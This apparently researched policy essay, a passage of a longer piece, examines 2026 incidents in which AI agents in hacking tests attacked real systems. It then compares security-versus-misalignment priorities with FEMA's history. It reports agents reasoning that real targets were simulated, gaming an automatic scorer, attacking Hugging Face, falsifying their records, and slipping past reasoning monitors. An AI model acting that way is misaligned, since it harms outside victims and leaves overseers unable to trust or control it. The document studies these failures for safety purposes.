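The researchers think Mythos 5 was engaging in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, it often said no and gave bad reasons. The most common reason, in 90% of answers, was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. In 34% of answers, the model argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the target it had picked must be part of the exercise. In 12%, it took the date, 2026, as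 a sign that the setting was artificial, although the date was correct.

Mythos 5 gave more bad reasons than any other model in the comparison, including less capable ones from Anthropic, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the bad reasons. All of these that the researchers identified supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. This is slightly weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because the maintainer was real and bad arguments are easier to find for a false conclusion than for a true one.

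Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that the cause was training, which favoured models that reach convenient conclusions because those models finish more tasks. They call their evidence indirect, since they didn't have detailed information about how Anthropic trained Mythos 5. They also relied heavily on the model's answers and written reasoning, which they had no sure way to verify, and they studied only hacking exercises.

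### How other models compared

Other models shared Mythos 5's fault. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm a real person. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack. The result depends somewhat on the question, though. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between words and actions in only three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

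They also built 100 simulated hacking exercises, each of which gave the agent a chance to attack an outsider unconnected to its task. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to the outsider and, when it did not, the main reason in its written reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver harmful code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
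| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 usually held back because it had met, or expected, a practical difficulty that a more capable model with the same disposition might overcome. A security team that counted only attacks would rate the two models equally safe. Opus 4.8's score is probably too low as well, since the model ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs.

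It is hard to tell whether Anthropic's newer models scored low because they are better behaved or just because they are better at noticing tests. They suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised the possibility in only 2% of runs, and models that suspect this generally don't attack. GPT-6 Astra's score is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. It might act differently if it believed that its targets were real.

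Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to ignore bad behaviour by a model that says it is in a simulation, because in July Mythos 5 said that a real person was part of a simulation.

### Anthropic's revised account

On 30 July Anthropic also disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems in three cases during tests built by an outside partner. The models' instructions stated that they had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake. Anthropic described the cases as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models kept writing that everything they could reach was part of a simulation.

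In September Anthropic withdrew that view. It said it should not have based such strong claims about the models' beliefs on the models' own statements. After a fuller study, it blamed the models' biased reasoning about whether the setting was real and their recklessness in pursuing a task. It had also found a fourth incident, from January, after its first search missed some records.

In one experiment, Anthropic took the pieces of evidence that Mythos 5 had encountered during its incident and showed them, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model that had no task to finish. The copies were much more likely to say that they were looking at a real system. The evidence was clear enough, but the model interpreted it differently when it had a reason to keep going.

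The three models that Anthropic studied in depth went wrong in different ways, although the same kind of mistake had let all of them onto the internet:

- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In replays it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.
- An internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it realised that its target was real. This may have been luck, since it carried on in most of the replays.
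- Opus 4.7 knew that it was attacking a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised this.

A purely operational report could have attributed all three incidents to the open connection, and Anthropic says closing it would have prevented them. But clearer authorisation would help a good deal with Opus 4.7 and perhaps not much with Mythos 5.

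Anthropic also checked whether its security measures would have caught the incidents. Its new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But monitors that read a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they would have accepted the model's reasoning that the setting was simulated and nobody was being hurt. A fault in the model's disposition would have defeated a security control, so even a security team with no interest in alignment has a reason to study dispositions.

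Anthropic's September assessment did not cover the British incident. Anthropic published a separate analysis of that incident on 23 October, the same day the institute published its own. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the record, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Kumari calls the work a joint review, but the two organisations exchanged findings and then published separate reports.

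Anthropic said in its analysis that its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately. It still thought the behaviour was worth studying because the underlying failures were "not necessarily specific to cyber incidents", according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

### The eleven weeks

AISI's August report explained how the agents reached outsiders and why nobody stopped them sooner. Järviniemi and colleagues later showed, on 23 October, that Mythos 5 would go on attacking people it described as real. An evaluator who had read only the AISI report would have known to restrict internet access and watch the agents, but not that telling an agent the truth about its targets might make no difference.

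The delay doesn't seem excessive for the work involved. The researchers ran 225 replays for each of ten models, designed 100 further exercises, and agreed terms with Anthropic for sharing unredacted records. Anthropic had also published its first findings about motivated reasoning on 31 August, so the field could learn before October that the models were partly at fault.

Neither AISI nor Anthropic could explain everything. AISI could change what the model knew and observe the effect, but it couldn't inspect the training. Anthropic was able to inspect the training but found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, and it was also judging its own product. Both have arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review their incidents.

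### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a weakness in a piece of software. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible. The agents were meant to work in isolation, but some found a way to leave each other messages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was on contract to METR.

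OpenAI published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on the same day, 26 August. Its aims were to reconstruct what the agents did, understand why the safeguards failed and prevent a repeat. Those are the aims of an ordinary security investigation, and the security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings. But OpenAI also said that the models' actions were ["misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks"]. It traced the behaviour to its research environment in May, more than two months earlier, and concluded that alignment had failed as much as security, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported.

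Two articles drew different lessons from the same report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) focused on the signs that OpenAI had missed. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), written for security professionals, stressed gaps in monitoring and governance. Both lessons are reasonable, since better monitoring in May might have prevented the attack in July. But a company could follow all of this advice without asking why the agents attacked anyone.

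Wijk and colleagues studied how the agents had worked together, why they joined the attack and how they tried to tamper with the records of their own work. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it into passing them on impossible tasks. This differed from The Decoder's report in late July that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal solutions to the test.

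The difference matters in practice because guarding the answers better would have been a solution only if the agents had just wanted the answers. They had worked out how to produce the answers within hours, but believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. They attacked another company to get round that check, which, as far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built.

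Agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined in anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would gather information for the others. Agents also learned to falsify parts of their own records. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained falsified passages, all of them small. This should worry security teams as much as anyone, because incident response depends on reliable records.

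METR's investigation excluded remedies, which were left to OpenAI's report. Its terms also excluded earlier incidents during training, which limited how much it could explain. In July, METR had urged companies to find out what "motives" lay behind such incidents and how training had produced those motives. In August, its investigators could say a lot about the agents' motives but much less about how training had produced them.

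The investigators weren't completely independent either. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they admit that some of their wording was influenced by a worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions, and they took no payment. They spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' unredacted reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, with a lot of help from AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

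Still, the study of conduct was not an afterthought. OpenAI (2026) announced METR's involvement on 29 July, and the investigators arrived that evening.

### Containing the models

Anthropic's first response was to contain its models. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company stopped outside organisations' hacking tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own, until better protection was in place. It then required testers to use a closed network by default, confirm that each task could be solved, state exactly what the model may do, and watch the model in real time. These requirements are almost the same as those on AISI's list.

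One of the rules shows how security work can depend on understanding a model's conduct. Anthropic tells testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The first wording still applies if somebody leaves a connection open. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, the models had read that they had no internet access, then found that they did, and several concluded that what they had found must be fake. A security engineer who didn't know this might treat the two wordings as equivalent.

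AISI also became stricter. In August it said testers would need to justify internet access. By October, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, it had decided to run future evaluations without internet access.

### Changing the training

Anthropic also searched its training process for the cause of its models' behaviour. It suspects reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn rewards during training without really doing the task. To test this, it trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that allowed cheating. In simulations based partly on the British and OpenAI incidents, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. It was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons to get a high score from an automatic grader. Anthropic's released models didn't behave as badly in the same simulations.

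The experiment shows that faulty training can produce this kind of conduct, but not that it caused the July incidents. Anthropic claims only that the incidents were probably related to faults it had failed to remove.

It had been trying to remove them since before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training for an earlier Mythos model after seeing signs of reward hacking. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the July incidents it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks while it built a monitor designed not to teach the model to evade monitoring. Most training had resumed by the end of August.

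In the clearest transfer of staff, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers also left model training temporarily to work on safeguards and security. The transfers began in April, so the July incidents didn't cause them. They also don't clearly show the crowding out that critics fear, because the people came mainly from product development, which halted most new features, and Anthropic doesn't mention taking anyone away from alignment research.

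Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it meant to release.

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI apparently stopped the launch because of these tests of the model's conduct. When it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, it used its tests for deception mainly to track progress.

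### Did security tests expose the misalignment, or did security take over the response?

Defenders of the security framing can point out that all the evidence came from security tests. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. It has now added one to its tests.

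Running the tests wasn't enough, however. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January, and nobody noticed it until August. The behaviour at OpenAI began in May. Both companies had the evidence in their own records, but read it closely only after agents had broken into somebody else's computers. Security monitoring found the British incident, but by chance, because one agent's traffic looked odd. People learned about misalignment from these records later, by replaying the attacks and studying the agents' reasoning.

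Critics are right that security remedies came first. AISI had contained its incident and announced new controls before it could say whether the agent knew what it was doing. But containing an incident before looking for its cause doesn't show a lack of concern about the cause. It would have been more worrying if AISI had stopped investigating after the August report, or if OpenAI had hired only CrowdStrike.

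None of the organisations has published what it spent on security and on alignment, so it is harder to tell whether security also received more effort. AISI describes "multiple workstreams" on the security of its tests and one alignment investigation with six authors, which suggests that security got more. Some of that imbalance exists because AISI can rebuild its own test environment but can only report what it learns about Mythos 5 and hope that Anthropic acts on it.

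The institute also depends on companies for access to their models. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in the autumn that Anthropic had withheld its newest model. Without early access, the institute can't study a model's hacking or its conduct before release.

The remedies could also make misalignment harder to see. AISI originally gave its agents internet access because a human attacker would have it. A closed network protects people outside the test from the agents, but researchers must then simulate the outside world, and at least one model, GPT-6 Astra, usually noticed the simulation.

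## Does concern about one danger displace concern about another?

Most people seem able to start worrying about a new danger without worrying less about an old one. Government agencies find this harder because they have to divide money, staff and authority. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States moved the Federal Emergency Management Agency into the new Department of Homeland Security, which was created mainly to fight terrorism, and the agency became less able to cope with a very large hurricane. Investigators disagreed about how much of the decline the move caused.

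Both cases test the critics' premise that attention and money are limited, so that a government concentrating on attackers will neglect misalignment.

### Headlines about human extinction

In an older dispute about AI, some critics also assume that concern about one danger displaces concern about another. They complain that talk of AI destroying humanity distracts people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

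One group of participants read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that their tone would be similar. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various harms, how likely each harm was within ten years, and how big its impact would be.

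As expected, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 points in June. Most ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, when they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Significant after adjustment? |
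|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Capability | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Just short |
| Impact | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, three or four would probably pass the usual 5% test by chance.

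The only sign of distraction is the fall in perceived impact in the May experiment. The fall was nearly half a point on a ten-point scale, which isn't trivial, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. But the June experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

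Hoes and Gilardi's experiments tested whether stories about AI escaping human control, a danger close to misalignment, distract people from other dangers. The dispute about security framing is instead about whether attention to security threats reduces concern about misalignment. To test that, researchers would have to show people stories about hackers and bioterrorists and see whether they became less worried about models that deceive their users. Hoes and Gilardi didn't do that, and they didn't compare the word "security" with "safety".

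Participants in the experiments also thought immediate harms much more likely than existential ones. So the experiments show that reading five headlines about a weaker worry did not displace a stronger one. Misalignment would probably worry people less than crime and terrorism, so concern about it might be easier to displace.

How people describe AI risk can affect how much the public cares about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised people for long, and that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. But they too compare extinction with everyday harms, and a message about hostile states might work differently from either.

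### The finite pool of worry

Psychologists have studied the same question with other dangers. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can only worry so much, so when one worry grows, others shrink. Elke Weber developed the idea to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. The 2008 recession seemed to fit it, because studies by Weber and by Lorraine Whitmarsh found that economic trouble had displaced concern about climate change.

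The Covid pandemic was a much harder test of whether people have a limited capacity for worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown, for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*. If that capacity were limited, concern about the climate should have fallen sharply.

Concern about climate change hardly changed. Three of the four measures of its perceived seriousness showed no significant difference. The fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose Covid.

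People were apparently just as worried about the climate during the pandemic as before, but they talked about it less. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic to 0.064% during it.

In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China. As people gave more attention to Covid and worried more about it, they gave less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it. They suggest that people may have a finite pool of *attention*. Weber co-wrote this paper and Whitmarsh had helped with the British survey, so both studies that weakened the hypothesis involved researchers whose earlier work had supported it.

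Crowding out depends more on attention than on worry, because a minister can be worried about misalignment and still spend every meeting on cyber-attacks.

Evensen and colleagues offer another explanation, that climate change had become a "permanent member" of many people's pool of worry since 2008. If so, long-held worries are harder to displace than new ones. Few people have worried about misalignment for long, so that concern might be as easy to displace as concern about climate change was during the recession.

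### From opinions to budgets

Someone filling in a survey can rate their concern about both biased AI and rogue AI at nine out of ten, since a high rating for one doesn't lower the other. But a minister with £10 million who gives £7 million to a team working on criminal misuse has at most £3 million left for misalignment, however worried she is about both.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Hoes and Gilardi result as evidence about individuals, which leaves open how institutions set agendas, spend money and choose experts. It contrasts the result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically"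 come at the expense of present ones.

Public opinion can still affect budgets indirectly, because politicians have less reason to stop funding work on either danger if voters remain worried about both. But very few voters know how a technical institute divides its staff, so the institute could neglect misalignment for years without any politician losing votes over it.

Even when a danger loses money or attention, concern about another danger may not be the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) assesses each premise of the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. One premise is that this talk increased hype and investment in AI. The paper suggests that ChatGPT may have increased both the investment and the talk, and adds that more investment wouldn't necessarily distract from present harms. The same caution applies to the history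 of the American disaster agency.

### How the disaster agency joined a security department

President Jimmy Carter created the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in 1979 out of more than 100 programmes and organisations. It had to help the country survive a foreign attack, particularly nuclear war, and help states deal with natural disasters. In a December 2005 paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, James Carafano and Richard Weitz write that the two missions "coexisted uneasily". Security officials in Washington cared more about civil defence, while state and local authorities cared more about floods.

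*The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA)*, a chapter of the Senate's report on Hurricane Katrina, describes how the agency did badly after Hurricane Andrew in 1992 and then improved under James Lee Witt, an experienced emergency manager. According to the chapter, the idea of moving FEMA came from a commission that reported in early 2001, months before the September 11 attacks. The commission wanted a homeland security agency built around FEMA that would plan for both natural and man-made crises.

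After the September 11 attacks, Congress merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security, including FEMA, which joined on 1 March 2003. The law made the new department responsible for natural disasters as well as terrorism.

But FEMA soon lost much of its work on preparedness, which means planning, training and equipping people before a disaster. *A Failure of Initiative*, the report of the House inquiry into Katrina, describes how this happened. President George W. Bush had proposed that FEMA run all preparedness for terrorism, but Congress gave that job to an office from the Justice Department with close links to the police. In 2003 Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, decided to move most grants for state and local preparedness to that office too. He and his aides thought that in an age of terrorism, preparedness needed to involve law enforcement.

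FEMA's director, Michael Brown, warned Ridge that separating preparation from response would make the response ineffective, but Ridge overruled him. In July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina struck, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, announced that he would take away FEMA's remaining preparedness work.

A senior official moved authority away from the people who dealt with hurricanes and gave terrorism as his reason. This is better evidence of displacement than a change of name followed by a change in spending.

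### Grants, scenarios and boats

GAO's *Homeland Security* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, came out weeks before the hurricane. In the 2005 financial year, Congress gave almost $2.4 billion to three grant programmes focused on terrorism and about $960 million to "all-hazards" programmes, which cover any kind of emergency. The terrorism programmes therefore received nearly three-quarters of the total. One of the three, for cities at high risk of attack, had grown from about $21 million in 2001 to $885 million.

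The all-hazards programmes had also grown substantially, though more slowly, so their share of the money fell even as the amount rose. The same distinction between share and amount complicates the argument about misalignment staff. Fire chiefs received more federal money than before the attacks, and might not have received it without them. But the growth wasn't secure. Grants to fire departments fell from $750 million in 2004 to $715 million in 2005, and the administration proposed $500 million for 2006.

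Twelve of the 15 disaster scenarios that the government used for planning were terrorist attacks. Officials used them to work out which skills emergency workers would need, but GAO found that 30 of the 36 skills on the resulting list applied to all kinds of disaster. Rescuing people from a collapsed building, for example, is much the same job after a bomb as after an earthquake. The main exception was prevention, where all five skills concerned only terrorism, since hurricanes can't be prevented. GAO concluded that the department's plans supported an all-hazards approach.

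Of 39 local emergency departments that answered GAO's question about training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. GAO did not choose the departments at random, so their answers may not be typical.

Terry Ebbert, who was in charge of homeland security for New Orleans, told the House inquiry that he had asked to buy cheap, flat-bottomed aluminium boats so that the police and fire departments could rescue people from floods. Officials turned him down because the rules tied most spending to weapons of mass destruction.

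Suzanne Mencer, who had run the grants office, said that local officials misread the rules. Cities could buy equipment for natural disasters if it would also be useful in an attack, and in 2004 the grants had paid for more than $1 billion of such equipment. Boats would presumably have qualified, since they would be useful if terrorists blew up a levee. But Ebbert needed the boats for floods, and cities will probably buy too few boats if they have to justify them by their use in a terrorist attack.

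Training was easier to adapt. Alabama held about 50 exercises a year, and federal rules required almost all of them to involve terrorism. Local officials could still practise evacuating a town, with an imaginary weapon as little more than a pretext.

### What happened to FEMA's own capacity

FEMA's ability to respond declined more clearly than the grants did. The agency once had a national response team of about 125 hand-picked people who went to disaster scenes and took charge of federal operations with state officials. William Carwile, who later led the federal response in Mississippi, told Congress that money for the teams dried up after 2002. They lost their dedicated communications equipment, stopped training together and split into smaller units. In June 2004 FEMA's senior disaster coordinators warned Brown in writing that the teams were unprepared.

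When Katrina struck, the agency had about 500 vacancies in a staff of roughly 2,500, and eight of its ten regions had acting directors. The directors of preparedness, response and recovery had all left since 2003.

FEMA had asked for money to fix some of this. According to the Senate chapter, the agency sought $100 million for catastrophe planning in the 2004 financial year. For 2005 it requested $20 million for a plan to house survivors and $80 million to improve the response teams. The department refused all three requests.

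People disagreed about whether FEMA's budget had fallen. Brown said the department had taken $77.9 million from the agency over three years, reducing its discretionary spending by 14.8%. The department's finance chief replied that much of what Brown called cuts was money that had moved to other offices along with the functions it funded, or unspent money from the 2002 Winter Olympics. He admitted that the department had taken $25 million from FEMA's base budget.

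The focus on terrorism doesn't fully explain this decline. Many staff were also reaching retirement age, and morale was very low. A national response team would be just as necessary after a nuclear bomb as after a hurricane, so a department that cared only about terrorism should have maintained it. The department seems to have neglected response in general while it built up prevention and local grants.

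### How far the inquiries blamed the reorganisation

The department's own inspector general found that a focus on terrorism had left the department unable to deal with the aftermath of Katrina, according to WUNC's *Report Slams Homeland Response to Katrina* (2006). The Senate report similarly accused the Bush administration of concentrating on terrorism to the detriment of disaster preparedness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says to Scrap FEMA*.

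The House inquiry was more careful about causes. It concluded that FEMA's problems with staffing, training and organisation made a poor performance "all but inevitable" in a disaster on that scale. But it presented the link between those problems and the loss of preparedness work as the view of "many" emergency managers. It also reported the opposing view of the fire chiefs' association, which supported Chertoff's plan to put preparedness in its own directorate. The inquiry added that FEMA's response to Katrina was in some respects larger than any before it.

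The Senate chapter on FEMA lists the agency's place in the department as only one of several possible reasons for its failure. It is much harsher about Brown and his senior staff, most of whom had little or no experience of emergencies before they joined. Several came from political campaigns. FEMA's recovery under Witt suggests that a good director mattered a great deal. Its failure after Hurricane Andrew shows that it could do badly even outside a security department.

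Others thought that failures outside Washington mattered more. The Los Angeles Times reported that the White House's own inquiry put much of the blame on state officials. The Senate committee identified four main causes, according to American City & County's *Senate Homeland Security Committee*. The first was that federal, state and local officials had all neglected to prepare for a catastrophe they had been warned about. The White House had an obvious interest in blaming the states, and Brown had one in blaming the department that had overruled him. But poor local planning and a weak federal agency could easily have made each other worse.

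Carafano and Weitz rejected the charge that the Department of Homeland Security had neglected natural disasters. They argued that FEMA had never had the resources for a catastrophe like Katrina, and that few people had complained about the speed of its response in the 2003 and 2004 hurricane seasons, after it joined the department.

In April 2005, four months before Katrina, Dave Liebersbach, president of the state emergency managers' association, gave Congress a different explanation for that record. He testified that FEMA had coped in 2004 because of programmes that predated the reorganisation. He expected it to fail in a similar season five years later if nothing changed. His forecast fits the decay of the response teams, and his explanation shows why a good performance soon after a reorganisation is weak evidence that the reorganisation did no harm.

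The evidence for displacement is strong for authority, mixed for money and weak for staff. Ridge moved authority for a reason connected with terrorism. The all-hazards grants fell as a share but mostly grew in amount, and many experienced staff might have left anyway.

### The reforms of 2006

The Senate committee wanted to replace FEMA with a new authority. Its head would have had a direct line to the president during major crises, and dramatic cuts to its budget or staff would have required Congress's approval (Claims Journal, 2006). These proposals addressed weaknesses Brown had complained about, since he had lost most of his arguments with the department over money and authority.

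The Heritage Foundation's *The Senate's Katrina Report Draft* said that some of the committee's recommendations would make the federal response worse.

In autumn 2006, Congress passed the Post-Katrina Emergency Management Reform Act, which kept FEMA in the Department of Homeland Security but returned most preparedness work to it. Congress evidently thought that an agency in a security department could deal with hurricanes if it handled both preparedness and response.

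### How the AI institutes compare

FEMA's experience suggests several conditions that make displacement more likely. The British and American AI institutes meet some of them.

| Condition | FEMA by 2005 | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules tie resources to deliberate attacks | Nearly three quarters of preparedness grants were for terrorism | No; its new £120 million is for AI capabilities and risks in general | Partly; its tests focus on "demonstrable risks" such as weapons and cyber-attacks |
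| Another body takes over part of the work | An office with police links took over preparedness | A separate unit will respond to incidents with rogue agents | Other agencies lead the testing of advanced models' cyber capabilities |
| Outsiders overrule it or refuse it money | Often | Unclear; it postponed a second round of alignment grants without giving a reason | Officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its reports |
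| It loses experienced people | About 500 vacancies | Its technical staff more than tripled in two years, but its chief scientist left | It has had trouble keeping a director |

The American centre looks more like FEMA than the British institute does. But the centre never had much of a record on misalignment to lose, while FEMA had two decades of experience with natural disasters.

The closest parallel for the British institute is the new National Agentic Security Unit. If the unit is responsible for containing rogue agents while the institute studies why they went wrong, each will need the other's records. Brown warned Ridge about this sort of separation, though the two British bodies may work together better than the two American offices did.

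The AI institutes are more likely than FEMA to come across the danger they might otherwise neglect. Tests of models' hacking skills have repeatedly exposed misalignment, whereas terrorism exercises don't help predict where hurricanes will land.

The AI institutes are at a disadvantage, however, because fewer outsiders are placed to notice neglect. Floods happen every year, so mayors and fire chiefs knew what they needed and complained to auditors and Congress before Katrina. No comparable group of local officials deals regularly with misalignment. If an institute neglected its alignment work as FEMA neglected its response teams, the people best placed to notice would mostly be its own staff and a few outside researchers, some of whom depend on it for grants.
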